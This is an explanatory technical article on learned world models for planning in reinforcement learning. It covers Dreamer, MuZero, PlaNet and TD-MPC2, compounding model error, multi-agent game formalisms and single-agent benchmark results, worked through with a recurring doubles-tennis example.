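# World models for planning in team-based and strategic multi-agent settings, and why they have been tested mostly on single-agent tasks

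## What a world model is, and what other agents add

A world model learns to predict how an environment changes when an agent acts in it. An agent is any system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot or a program that plays a video game. Given the current state and a possible action, the model predicts the next state and usually the reward, a number that scores how well the agent is doing. The agent can then compare actions by their predicted results without trying each one. Most research on world models belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect more reward.

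A world model works somewhat like a person hitting a ball against a wall. The player ignores the colour of the bricks and tracks the ball's position, speed and spin. A world model's latent state is a similar summary, a vector or set of codes that condenses what the agent has observed. The player can also predict the next few seconds, for example that a hard, low shot will come back fast at knee height and force a hurried stroke. When a world model predicts a chain of states and rewards in this way, without acting in the environment, the chain is called an imagined rollout.

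The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026) represents a world model as a function f that takes a state s and an action a and predicts the next state and reward. Feeding each predicted state back into f gives a rollout of any length, which the agent scores by adding up the predicted rewards, usually discounting later ones. Small errors compound because each prediction starts from the one before.

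The latent state is computed by the model's encoder from past observations and actions. It need not match the environment's true state one for one. A model can also predict latent states accurately without being useful. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the extreme case of an encoder that maps every situation to the same constant, which makes the model's predictions of its next latent state perfect but useless. Zhu's standard is "control sufficiency", which means that an agent that sees only the latent state should be able to do as well as one that has the whole history.

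### Where the idea came from

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. The idea entered machine learning in its present form around 1990, in two separate lines of work. In one, Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* coupled two neural networks. A model network predicted the next inputs, including "pain" and "pleasure" inputs that carried the reward. A controller network chose the actions and learned by tracing pain and pleasure back through the model's predictions. In one test, the controller had to balance a pole on a cart without information about speeds. In the best runs, which used the exact equations of the cart and pole instead of a learned model, balancing times rose from about 25 steps to more than 1,000 within a few hundred trials.

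Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* presented Dyna, which applies one learning rule to both real experience and hypothetical experience from a learned model. Sutton tested it in a maze of 6 by 9 cells with a reward only at the goal. The program took 0, 10 or 100 hypothetical steps for every real one. With 100, it generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. The hypothetical steps helped because they spread the value of the goal back along the path between real moves, whereas without a model each early trip teaches the program about only one more step back from the goal. The paper does not cite Schmidhuber, who cited Sutton only for an earlier learning rule.

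Sutton also changed the maze after 1,000 steps, closing the short path and opening a longer one. One version of Dyna almost stopped earning rewards. Two others, which kept a value for each action in each cell, found the new route after about 800 more steps. A learned model can go out of date, and how fast an agent recovers depends on what else it has learned.

Modern work on world models began with Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits as the first paper to make the approach work at scale on pixel inputs. Their agent had three parts. A vision network compressed each video frame into a short latent vector, a memory network predicted the next vector from the current one and the action, and a very small controller picked the action. In a task built on the shooter *Doom*, the agent had to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters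 across a room. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play, fitted the model to them, and then trained the controller (1,088 weights) entirely inside the model. In the real game, the agent survived about 1,100 time steps on average, and the task counted as solved at 750.

In the first attempts, the controller found movements that stopped the model's monsters from ever firing, or that put out fireballs as they formed. These tricks did not work in the real game. Any method that optimises against a learned model is also, in effect, searching for the model's mistakes. Ha and Schmidhuber countered this by raising the "temperature", a setting for how much randomness the model adds to its predictions. At a temperature of 0.1, the controller scored 2,086 out of a possible 2,100 inside the model but 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random play at 210. At 1.15, it scored 918 inside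 the model and 1,092 in the real game.

### Models for choosing actions and models that generate video

The term now covers much more than this. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from a company that builds such systems, sorts them by output. Renderers produce pixels for people to look at, simulators produce a state that people and programs can compute on, and planners produce actions. Under this scheme, Google's Genie 3, which generates a scene frame by frame as a user moves through it, is a renderer, and model-based agents are planners. *Solaris* (2026), which describes a multiplayer video model for the game *Minecraft*, uses the separate name "video world models" for systems that rely on video generation, because work on them typically does not address planning or abstract representations.

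Part of the difference is in how actions are treated. A model trained only on video, with no record of what the players chose, predicts what usually happens next. If it was trained on many ball games in which a player near the net smashes the ball, it will predict a smash. A planner needs to predict what would happen if the same player dropped the ball short instead, but the model averages over the choices in its data, as Zhu points out. Training on video alone can still give a model useful prior knowledge before it trains on data that includes actions.

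Genie 3 does respond to a user's input, though, so responding to actions is not enough to make a model useful for planning. It also matters which errors the model makes. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Liu and Tang on models of Atari games. The models drew the moments when a player scores or a game ends about as well as any other moment, but replacing those moments and their immediate neighbours with real observations removed a median 70% of the error in return (total reward). Replacing the same number of frames, chosen because they looked most wrong, removed less of the error than replacing frames at random. Accurate images are therefore weak evidence that a model is good enough for an agent to choose actions with.

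### Learning with a model and without one

A model-free agent learns a policy (a rule from observations to actions) or a value function (an estimate of future reward) directly from real experience. A model-based agent fits a world model to that experience and then uses the model. The usual motive is sample efficiency, meaning good performance from a given amount of real interaction. Sutton's program with 100 hypothetical steps needed very few real trips through the maze, though it did far more computing per trip. The drawback is model bias, as with the monsters that never fired. Zidan and colleagues treat the two approaches as ends of a continuum because many strong agents mix them.

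Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways of using the model. In background planning, the agent uses simulated experience to improve a policy or value function across many states ahead of time, then acts with a quick lookup. This is called training in imagination when the simulated experience consists of imagined rollouts. In decision-time planning, the agent runs the model forward from its current state, compares possible futures, picks one action and usually discards the calculation. A tennis player who rehearses rallies in bed the night before is training in imagination, while one who weighs a lob against a smash as the ball arrives is planning at decision time. Background planning leaves little to compute during play, but it has to cover situations that may never come up. Decision-time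 planning concentrates on the current situation, but it takes time that a fast game may not allow.

Either way, the model need not be exact. Alver and Precup call a model "performance-resembling" if any policy that does at least as well as another in the model also does at least as well in reality. A model in which the monsters never fire does not meet this definition, because every policy survives in it.

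### From one player to two teams

The ball player at the wall fits the standard formal setting for a single agent, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). At each step the environment has a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the next state follows a distribution p(s′ | s, a) that depends only on s and a. The agent receives observations, such as a glimpse of the ball, rather than s itself, and chooses each action based on its past observations and actions.

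In a two-against-two game on a court with a net, Ana and Ben play against Carla and Dev. Ana stands at the front with her back to Ben and cannot see him. Ben sees Ana and most of the court but has a poor view of the ball when it is close to the net. What happens next depends on what all four players do, so a model of this game needs p(s′ | s, a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄). The four actions at one step make up the joint action. A Markov game is a setting in which several agents act on a shared state, each with its own reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lloyd Shapley in 1953 and Michael Littman in 1994.

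The type of game depends on the players' rewards. If Ana and Carla play one-on-one, and every point one wins is a point the other loses, they are in a two-player zero-sum game. When all four are on court, Ana and Ben share one reward, Carla and Dev share another, and the two rewards sum to zero. This is a Markov game between teams, with partial observation. If Ana and Ben practise against a ball machine, there is only one shared reward, and the problem is a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, the standard model of a team whose members each see only part of the state. Its solution is a joint policy with one rule per player, and each rule can use only what that player has observed.

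If two people who always play the same way replaced the machine, nothing would change formally. Their habits would be part of the environment, just as the monsters' behaviour was part of what Ha and Schmidhuber's model learned. This is why a team benchmark can include enemies and still be a Dec-POMDP, as in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles in which a learning team fights units run by the game's built-in AI.

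Teams often train with more information than they have during play. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the learning algorithm may use everyone's observations, or even the true state, but during play each agent acts on its own observations. Ana and Ben, for example, can study overhead video with a coach before a match, but during the match each sees only their own view. *MARLadona* (2024), a paper on cooperative team play, used this scheme partly because it gives the learner privileged information and handles varying numbers of agents. The scheme can make planning difficult, because a world model that needs every player's view as input can be used in training but not in a match, unless the players can share what they see.

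Opponents can also learn. Many game-playing systems train by self-play, in which an agent practises against copies of itself, often including earlier versions. AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's programs for Go and other board games, combined self-play with search. Self-play lets opponents improve along with the learner, but it can also lead to conventions that outsiders don't understand. For example, Ana and Ben may settle on a raised racket as the sign for "you take this one", which means nothing to a new partner.

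A learner's goal is less obvious against a capable opponent than in a maze. The usual answer is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Suppose Ana can serve left or right while Carla has to commit to one side. Carla's team wins the point if she guesses correctly, and Ana's team wins it if she doesn't. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, Ana averages 0 by serving each way half the time, whatever Carla does, and no other serving pattern guarantees her as much. If she serves left 70% of the time, Carla can cover the left every time, and Ana's average falls to 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. That loss of 0.4 relative to equilibrium play is the exploitability of Ana's strategy. Carla can take advantage of any predictable choice, so a good strategy here has to be random, whereas an agent in a maze can settle on one best action in each cell. Teams complicate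 this a little because the definition considers only one player changing strategy at a time, so Ana and Ben may be stuck in an equilibrium that both would gain by leaving together.

In a team-based strategic setting, teammates have different information and face opponents who adapt. Ana has to guess what Ben can see and what he will do, and both have to allow for Carla noticing where the serves go. A Dec-POMDP models the guessing between Ana and Ben but not Carla's adjustment, and a two-player zero-sum game does the reverse.

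Most research on learned world models concerns a single agent, so it leaves open whether they help agents plan in that combined setting. Zidan and colleagues observe that most modern world models operate within the POMDP framework, which has one decision-maker, and Zhu's October 2026 introduction formulates even the "generalist agent" that way. Some work has included opponents, however. MuZero, a DeepMind system, reached superhuman play in the two-player games of Go, chess and shogi by searching ahead with a model it had learned. None of these games has teammates, and both players can see every piece.

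## Three ways to choose actions with a learned latent model

MuZero searches a tree of possible futures before each move. Two other designs are common. Dreamer agents train a policy on imagined rollouts and then act without searching. Trajectory optimisers such as PlaNet and TD-MPC2 sample many short action sequences before each action and refine the best ones.

Ana practises alone against a ball machine, and a coach awards points for each shot. She has two shots to play and can lob or smash each time. Her world model predicts the points for each shot, and a value function estimates the points she can expect afterwards. The value function is still crude and gives the position after the first shot a value of 2, whichever shot she played. Later points count as much as early ones.

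| First shot, second shot | Points for first | Points for second | Value of final position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lob, lob | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| lob, smash | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| smash, lob | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| smash, smash | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that looked one shot ahead would smash, because 1 + 2 is more than 0 + 2. If it looked two shots ahead, it would lob first, because a lob followed by a smash has the highest total.

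### Training in imagination: Dreamer

Dreamer's world model is a recurrent state-space model. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced this design for PlaNet, and Dreamer took it over. It splits the latent state into a deterministic part h and a random part z. At each step, a recurrent network computes h from the previous latent state and the previous action:

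hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The model then has two ways to estimate zₜ. The prior, p(zₜ | hₜ), uses only the remembered past. The posterior, q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ), also uses the new observation xₜ. Suppose the ball passes behind a pillar. The deterministic part stores the ball's speed and direction, the prior spreads probability over the places where the ball might come out, and the posterior concentrates on the place where it reappears. The agent samples zₜ from the posterior in real play and from the prior in imagined rollouts, which have no new observations.

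The random and deterministic parts of the state both matter. A purely random model has trouble retaining information over many steps, and a purely deterministic one can represent only a single future, which makes its errors easy for a planner to exploit. When Hafner and colleagues removed the random part from PlaNet, the agent did not learn at all. They suggest that the noise may give plans a margin of safety.

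Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe DreamerV3, the third version of the agent. It fits the model to stored experience with three losses:

- The prediction loss (weight 1) penalises errors in reconstructing the observation, in predicting the reward, and in predicting whether the episode continues.
- The dynamics loss (weight 1) moves the prior towards the posterior. It uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.
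- The representation loss (weight 0.1) uses the same divergence but moves the posterior towards the prior, which makes latent states easier to predict.

An encoder that ignored the observations would reduce the last two losses to zero, because there would be nothing left to predict. To prevent this, DreamerV3 stops counting either loss once it falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so training then concentrates on the prediction loss.

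The agent also has an actor, which is its policy, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Both learn entirely from latent states. Each imagined rollout starts from a latent state taken from real experience. The actor picks actions, the model predicts the resulting states and rewards for up to 16 steps, and the critic estimates the reward after that.

The training target is the λ-return. Let rₜ be the reward that follows the action at step t, vₜ₊₁ the critic's value for the state that this action leads to, γ the discount factor (0.997 in DreamerV3), and cₜ a number that is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. Then

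Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁]

and at the end of the rollout, R is simply the critic's value. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far to rely on the critic and how far on the model. With λ = 0, the target is one predicted reward plus the critic's value for the next state. With λ = 1, it is the sum of all the predicted rewards up to the end of the rollout plus the critic's value there.

For Ana's lob followed by a smash, λ = 0 gives the one-step estimate, 0 + 2 = 2, and λ = 1 gives the total of 4. With λ = 0.5, the return is 0 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The returns for the other three sequences are 2 for two lobs, 3 for a smash followed by a lob, and 2 for two smashes.

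The critic learns to predict these returns. The actor changes the probability of each action in proportion to the return minus the critic's value for the state where it was taken, so actions that do better than expected become more likely. DreamerV3 scales this difference down when returns are large and adds a small bonus for keeping the policy varied. The first Dreamer, described in *Dream to Control* (2019), instead backpropagated the return through the model's predictions to find how to change the actions.

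Suppose Ana's actor starts by choosing each shot half the time. The λ-returns then average 2.5 after a first lob and 2.5 after a first smash, so the first batch of rollouts does not favour either. The actor does learn about the second shot, because after a lob, a smash returns 4 and another lob returns 2. The batch also corrects the critic, whose value for the position after a lob moves from 2 towards 3, and for the position after a smash from 2 towards 1. Once the critic reaches those values, the averages become 3 for the lob and 2 for the smash, and the actor begins to prefer the lob. The results of the second shot therefore affect the choice of the first through the critic, over several rounds of training.

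During Ana's match, DreamerV3 updates its latent state from each new observation and samples an action from the actor, without lookahead. Even in a position unlike those in training, it does not use its model to search for a better action.

### Tree search: MuZero

MuZero does much of its computation when planning from the current position. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) builds the model from three functions. The representation function turns past observations into an initial latent state. The dynamics function takes a latent state and a possible action and returns a reward and the next latent state. The prediction function takes a latent state and returns a probability for each action (the policy) and a value. AlphaZero used the rules of the game to move from one position to the next, and MuZero replaces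 those rules with the dynamics function.

Each node in the search tree is a latent state, and each branch is an action. The search repeats three stages, and one pass through all three is called a simulation.

1. **Selection.** Starting at the current state, the search follows the branch with the highest score until it reaches one that it has not yet explored. The score of action a is Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)). Here Q(a) is the average return found through that branch so far, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. P(a) is the probability from the prediction function, N(a) counts the visits to the branch, and N counts the visits to all the branches at that node. The factor c starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly as visits accumulate.
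2. **Expansion.** The dynamics function computes the reward and latent state at the new branch, and the prediction function gives a policy and value for it.
3. **Backup.** The search adds up the rewards along the path and the new value, and uses the total to update the average and the visit count of every branch it passed through.

The second term of the score shrinks as a branch is visited more, so the search sometimes tries other branches even when one looks best.

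For Ana's problem, we give both shots a probability of 0.5, divide returns by 4 to scale them, and break ties in favor of the smash. The first simulation starts with a smash and returns 1 + 2 = 3. Because this result is good, the second also starts with a smash, but it continues with another smash and returns only 1. The average for a first smash drops to 2. The smash then scores 0.79 and the untried lob scores 0.88, so the third simulation starts with a lob and returns 0 + 2 = 2. The fourth consists of a lob and then a smash, and returns 4. The fifth and sixth follow the same path and return 4 again if deeper predictions agree with the value already there.

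After six simulations, the lob has four visits and an average of 3.5, and the smash has two visits and an average of 2. MuZero picks its move with probabilities based on the visit counts, so it will usually lob. The search never reached a smash followed by a lob, although that sequence is worth 3. Skipping weak branches makes tree search practical in games with many moves, but it depends on policy and value predictions that are good enough to identify those branches.

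MuZero also uses its search to train its networks. It stores the games it plays, takes a stretch of a recorded game, and runs its model forward for five steps using the actions from that game. At each step, it compares three predictions with targets. The predicted reward should match the observed reward. The predicted policy should match each action's share of the search visits at that point, which in Ana's case would be two thirds for the lob. The predicted value should match the final result in a board game, and in an Atari game the next several rewards plus the value that the search found after them. Because the search improves on the raw policy, training the policy to imitate it gives the next search a better policy to start from.

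These targets don't include the observation, so the latent state only has to support correct predictions of rewards, values and policies. The aim is for rewards in the model to add up to the same total as in the real environment, which does not require the model's states to correspond to real ones. A model of Ana's court trained this way would not need to store the colour of the bricks. Such a model also learns some rules without being given them. Schrittwieser and colleagues block illegal moves only at the root of the search tree. Deeper in the tree, they rely on the network having learned not to propose moves that never occur in real games.

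The model has limits that matter once there are other players. Its dynamics function is deterministic, returning one next state for each action. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that the method does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. In chess, the tree can alternate between the two players' moves because both see the same board, but in the game at the net, Ben does not know what Carla sees.

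### Trajectory optimisation: PlaNet and TD-MPC2

PlaNet uses the same kind of model as Dreamer but has no actor or critic. It plans with the cross-entropy method. For each of the next 12 steps, PlaNet keeps a bell curve over possible actions. It samples 1,000 action sequences from these curves, runs each one through the model, and adds up the predicted rewards. It then refits the curves to the best 100 sequences. After ten rounds, it executes the average action for the first step, observes what happens, and starts again with fresh curves. Each decision takes 12 × 1,000 × 10 = 120,000 predicted steps, which is feasible because the model doesn't have to generate images while planning.

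This method gives no credit for anything that happens after the last planned step. In Ana's problem, the points from the two shots alone are 2 for lob then smash and also 2 for smash then lob, so PlaNet could not tell the two plans apart. The value of the final position makes the difference. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, add such a value. Their agent scores a sequence of H actions by its predicted rewards plus a terminal value, Q, for the latent state and action at the end:

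score = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹rₕ₋₁ + γᴴQ(zₕ, aₕ), with h = H

TD-MPC2 has an encoder, a latent dynamics function, a reward predictor, a terminal value function and a policy prior. The policy prior proposes some of the candidate action sequences, so the planner does not rely only on random guesses. Training runs the latent dynamics forward along stored sequences and penalises three errors: the distance between the predicted latent state and the encoder's output for the real next observation, the error in the reward, and the error in the value. The value target is the observed reward plus the discounted value of the next state. To avoid overestimating values, Hansen and colleagues train five value functions and use the lower estimate from two picked at random.

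In Ana's problem, the planner starts with even odds for each shot and samples the four sequences equally often. It weights each sequence here by e raised to the power of its total score, which gives lob then smash about 64% of the weight. It then resets the odds to match the weights, giving 73% for lobbing first and 68% for smashing second. After another round of sampling and reweighting, these rise to 93% and 89%. Ana plays the lob. She then plans again from the resulting position, and the planner starts with the rest of the old plan, moved forward by one step. TD-MPC2 works with continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, so it uses bell curves where this example uses odds. Hansen and colleagues call the extension to discrete actions an open problem.

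The real systems have the following budgets when they choose an action.

| Agent | Work on Ana's next shot | Typical work in the real system | What covers the time after the last predicted step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | One pass through the actor | No predicted steps | The critic, during training |
| MuZero | Six simulations | 800 simulations per move in board games, 50 per search in Atari | The value at each new node |
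| PlaNet | Four sequences of two shots, sampled in each round | 120,000 predicted steps per decision | Nothing |
| TD-MPC2 | The same, plus four terminal values per round | A fixed number of sampling rounds per action | The terminal value |

The table omits training compute, which is large for DreamerV3 and MuZero. DreamerV3 runs imagined rollouts throughout training, and MuZero searches to choose every move in its training games. PlaNet's training is simpler because it only fits the model.

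### Reconstructing observations or predicting embeddings

The agents also differ in how they learn a useful latent state. PlaNet and DreamerV3 train a decoder to reconstruct each image from the latent state, so the state has to contain information about the scene. Both agents use the decoder only in training and choose actions without generating images. Reconstruction gives a rich training signal even when rewards are rare, but it also uses capacity on details irrelevant to the task. Hafner and colleagues point out that the right balance varies. Complex 3D scenes contain detail that a controller does not need, while in games with static backgrounds a few pixels may decide the outcome, like those that make up the ball in Ana's game.

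Joint-embedding prediction does not use a decoder. An encoder turns each observation into an embedding, a vector that summarises it, and a predictor is trained to predict the embedding of the next observation. TD-MPC2 trains its latent state partly this way. Hansen and colleagues argue that predicting raw observations far ahead is difficult and does not necessarily lead to good control. *MuDreamer* (2024) removes the reconstruction loss from DreamerV3.

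In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to more than a million hours of internet video, training a network to predict the embeddings of hidden parts of each clip. An embedding can keep the path of a moving object and leave out details that a pixel-generating model would have to guess, such as the position of each blade of grass in a field. The videos included no action data, so the model could not yet be used for planning. The team then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of robot video, with the robot arm's movements also given as an input.

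The planner encodes a photograph of the result the robot should achieve, samples action sequences with the cross-entropy method, and looks for the one whose predicted embedding ends up closest to the photograph's embedding. Assran and colleagues ran the same planner with Cosmos, a video-generating model from Nvidia. On one graphics card, Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose an action with 80 samples per round, while the embedding model took 16 seconds with 800, making the embedding model about 150 times faster per sample.

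Joint-embedding prediction is vulnerable to collapse, Zhu's case of an encoder that gives every observation the same embedding. V-JEPA 2 avoids this by taking its targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder and blocking the training signal from that copy. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses a more direct method. Its loss combines the squared error of the predicted embedding with a penalty that makes the embeddings, taken together, follow a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions. A constant embedding cannot follow that distribution, so the penalty rules it out. The method has one important setting to tune, compared with six in the closest earlier method.

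In a simple task where an agent moves between two rooms, LeWorldModel did worse than the methods it was compared with, although it beat them on harder tasks. Maes and colleagues suspect the penalty caused the weaker result, because a scene with so little variety does not fit the spread-out, high-dimensional distribution that the penalty encourages. They also trained a decoder afterwards to check what information a latent vector of 192 numbers kept. The decoder recovered the overall scene, but predicted sequences lost finer details such as the angle of the robot's gripper.

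LeWorldModel learns without rewards and, like V-JEPA 2, plans towards a goal image. A goal image suits a robot moving a cup, but is harder to use in a match, because no single picture shows what winning a rally looks like and many different positions are equally good. TD-MPC2 avoids this problem by combining embedding prediction with rewards and values. *MA-JEPA* (Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) applies a similar combination to teams.

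MuZero trains its latent state only to predict rewards, values and policies, not to reconstruct observations or predict embeddings. The state can therefore be very compact, but it is tied to the task and to what the agent's own play has revealed. Training does not push the state to encode a detail that has never affected a reward, such as an opponent's unusual habit.

### Why errors grow, and why agents find them

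How fast errors compound over a rollout depends on the environment as well as the model. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that if the model adds an error of at most ε at each step, and the environment multiplies existing error by at most L per step, the error after k steps is at most ε(1 + L + … + Lᵏ⁻¹). If the model misplaces a ball by up to 1 centimetre at each step, the bound after ten steps is 10 centimetres with L = 1 and about 26 centimetres with L = 1.2. Sudden events, such as a ball clipping the top of the net, have the same effect as a very large L, because a tiny difference in height decides which side the ball lands on.

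Experiments show the same pattern. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that two agents trained on fixed datasets did clearly worse as the simulated rollouts grew from one step to five. A model that generated the whole sequence at once, and so never took its own predictions as input, avoided the problem. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a study of drone control, found that when a conventional predictor built on its own predictions, its error grew to more than twice its error when given the true past at every step. The gap was much smaller for a model that predicted in latent space. As a similar precaution, part of the training loss for the robot model in V-JEPA 2 covers two steps in a row.

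Shorter rollouts reduce this kind of error but make the agent depend more on its value function. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out that short rollouts often end in states the value function was not trained on, where its estimates tend to be far too high. Longer rollouts discount that final value more heavily, but how much this helps depends on the discount factor. At DreamerV3's 0.997, a value 16 steps ahead still counts for about 95% of its size, so a target that relied only on the end of the rollout would include nearly all of the value function's error.

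Random errors are a bigger problem when the agent chooses among sequences by their predicted value. Suppose all four of Ana's sequences are really worth 2, and the model misjudges each one by +1 or −1 at random. The errors average out to zero, but there is a 15 in 16 chance that at least one sequence looks better than it is, and the planner will then pick an overrated one. On average, the chosen sequence looks better than it is by 0.875. With a thousand candidates, as in PlaNet, the planner is almost certain to find an overrated one.

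Researchers call this model exploitation. It explains the controller that learned to stop the monsters in *Doom* from firing. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a conference version of Ha and Schmidhuber's work, gives the usual explanation, that the policy moves into states unlike the training data, where the model is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. An exploitable model is thus close to the reverse of Alver and Precup's "performance-resembling" model. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. Under a looser definition, it derives a "safe horizon" within which an agent can avoid exploitation.

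Dreamer and the trajectory optimisers run into this problem differently. Dreamer trains one policy against the model for a long time, so the policy can learn to exploit a flaw repeatedly. A trajectory optimiser searches afresh at every decision, and each search can find a flaw. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measures how often such planners, run on several published latent models, choose plans that exploit the model's errors. It finds that limiting the size of the actions removes only some of these plans. Assran and colleagues had used such a limit, capping each movement of the robot arm at about 13 centimetres because their model's training data contained few larger ones.

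Other remedies make the agent rely less on the model's predictions. Some agents train several models and prefer plans on which the models agree, and others shorten the rollout when the model is uncertain. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that none of the remedies in use eliminates compounding error. Replanning at every step also helps, because the agent then plans from a new observation instead of a predicted state. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on a task that requires swinging a two-part pendulum upright. The differences were small, which the paper attributes to a short horizon and to replanning at each step.

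But replanning cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time. If the model predicts that the monsters never fire, a new plan will rest on the same prediction. Correcting the mistake takes new experience. PlaNet, DreamerV3, MuZero and TD-MPC2 all keep collecting data with the current agent and refitting the model, so when an action works only in the model, its real result ends up in the training data. When Hafner and colleagues trained PlaNet only on data from random actions, it did worse on all six tasks, and it needed data from its own planning to succeed on three of them.

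## Experiments with one agent

In a typical single-agent experiment, researchers choose a set of tasks, give every program a limited number of steps (the interaction budget), and compare the final scores to measure sample efficiency.

### One configuration for more than 150 tasks

Reinforcement learning programs usually need new settings for each new kind of task. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) tested whether DreamerV3 could avoid this by running it with a single configuration on more than 150 tasks in eight groups, including Atari games, 3D mazes, simulated robots and *Minecraft*. They compared it with specialist programs and with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used model-free algorithm, also run with a single configuration.

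DreamerV3 beat PPO in all eight groups. It matched or beat the specialized methods everywhere except on the smallest Atari budget, where EfficientZero scored higher under different settings. DreamerV3 uses the same configuration for every task but, as Luo and colleagues point out, learns a separate model and policy for each one.

The saving in experience is clear in DMLab, a set of 30 tasks in 3D environments. In their preprint, Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV3 averaged 71% of human performance after 100 million steps, with each task's score capped at 100%. With the same number of steps, PPO reached 36% and IMPALA, a model-free program built for large-scale training, reached 31%. IMPALA reached 66% with ten times as many steps and 85%, above DreamerV3's score, with a hundred times as many. However, PPO runs about ten times faster than DreamerV3 at a common setting because it reuses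 each piece of experience less.

The best-known result comes from *Minecraft*, where the agent had to obtain a diamond. To do this, it must obtain 12 items in sequence, from a log through an iron pickaxe to the diamond, in a world newly generated for each episode. The agent earns one point for each new item, and an episode ends after 36,000 steps (30 minutes) or when the agent dies. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond. Hafner and colleagues trained ten agents for 100 million steps each, and all ten found at least one diamond. PPO and two other model-free programs found none. Earlier programs that succeeded needed recordings of human play or a curriculum of easier tasks.

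DreamerV3 rarely found diamonds, however, obtaining one in only 0.4% of episodes by the end of training. The experiment also used an easier version of the game, in which crafting an item took a single action and blocks broke within a few steps instead of hundreds. Without the faster block breaking, an untrained agent choosing at random among 25 actions would have to pick the same one about 400 times in a row to break a block of wood, which has a probability of about 1 in 10⁵⁶⁰.

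Hafner and colleagues also tested which losses mattered most by stopping either the reconstruction loss or the reward and value losses from shaping the latent state on 14 tasks. DreamerV3 relied mainly on reconstruction, unlike MuZero, which never reconstructs observations. This result suggests that a Dreamer agent could learn much of its model from data without rewards.

### Atari with two hours of play

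Researchers usually report Atari results as a percentage of human performance:

score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

A random player averages −20.7 in Pong and the human reference player 14.6, so an agent that averages 19.9 gets 115%.

MuZero (Schrittwieser et al., 2019) set the early record on 57 Atari games, with a median human-normalized score of about 2,040%. It trained on 20 billion frames per game, equal to more than ten years of continuous play. Later comparisons allowed 200 million frames per game, or roughly 1,000 hours. For that amount of training, the DreamerV3 preprint reports medians of 830% for DreamerV3, 693% for MuZero and 180% for PPO.

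The Atari 100k benchmark is much stricter. It has 26 games and allows 400,000 frames in each, about two hours of play. The agent repeats every action for four frames, so it makes only 100,000 decisions per game. The scores below come from the preprint by Hafner and colleagues, except those for Simulus, a 2025 agent that trains in imagination. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists Simulus's published scores for each game, from which its averages are calculated.

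| Agent | How it learns | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Model-free | 11% | 2% |
| SPR | Model-free, built for small budgets | 62% | 40% |
| SimPLe | Trains in imagination | 33% | 13% |
| IRIS | Trains in imagination | 105% | 29% |
| DreamerV3 | Trains in imagination | 125% | 49% |
| Simulus | Trains in imagination | 165% | 98% |
| EfficientZero | Tree search, as in MuZero | 190% | 109% |

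A few games have a large effect on DreamerV3's mean. Boxing and Krull contribute about 50 of the 125 points, while DreamerV3 scored zero in Freeway. Its median was 49%, so in about half of the games its improvement over random play was less than half of the human player's.

EfficientZero (2021) has the highest scores in the table, but its numbers are not strictly comparable. It used larger images than the standard setting, received information about lost lives, and restarted levels early, which gave it more varied experience. EfficientZero V2 (2024) extended the method to continuous control and beat DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks. Training in imagination therefore has no clear advantage over search on this benchmark. Agents with some kind of model did outperform PPO, which learned almost nothing in two hours. Their advantage over SPR is less consistent, since SimPLe scored lower than SPR on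 both measures and IRIS had a lower median.

### Robot bodies and robot arms

Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 with a single configuration on 104 continuous-action tasks from four collections, including walking, handling objects and moving a simulated hand with realistic muscles. Overall, TD-MPC2 learned faster and reached higher scores than DreamerV3, the original TD-MPC and SAC, a model-free algorithm. SAC and DreamerV3 were prone to numerical failures on the hardest walking tasks, which use a simulated dog with 38 separate controls.

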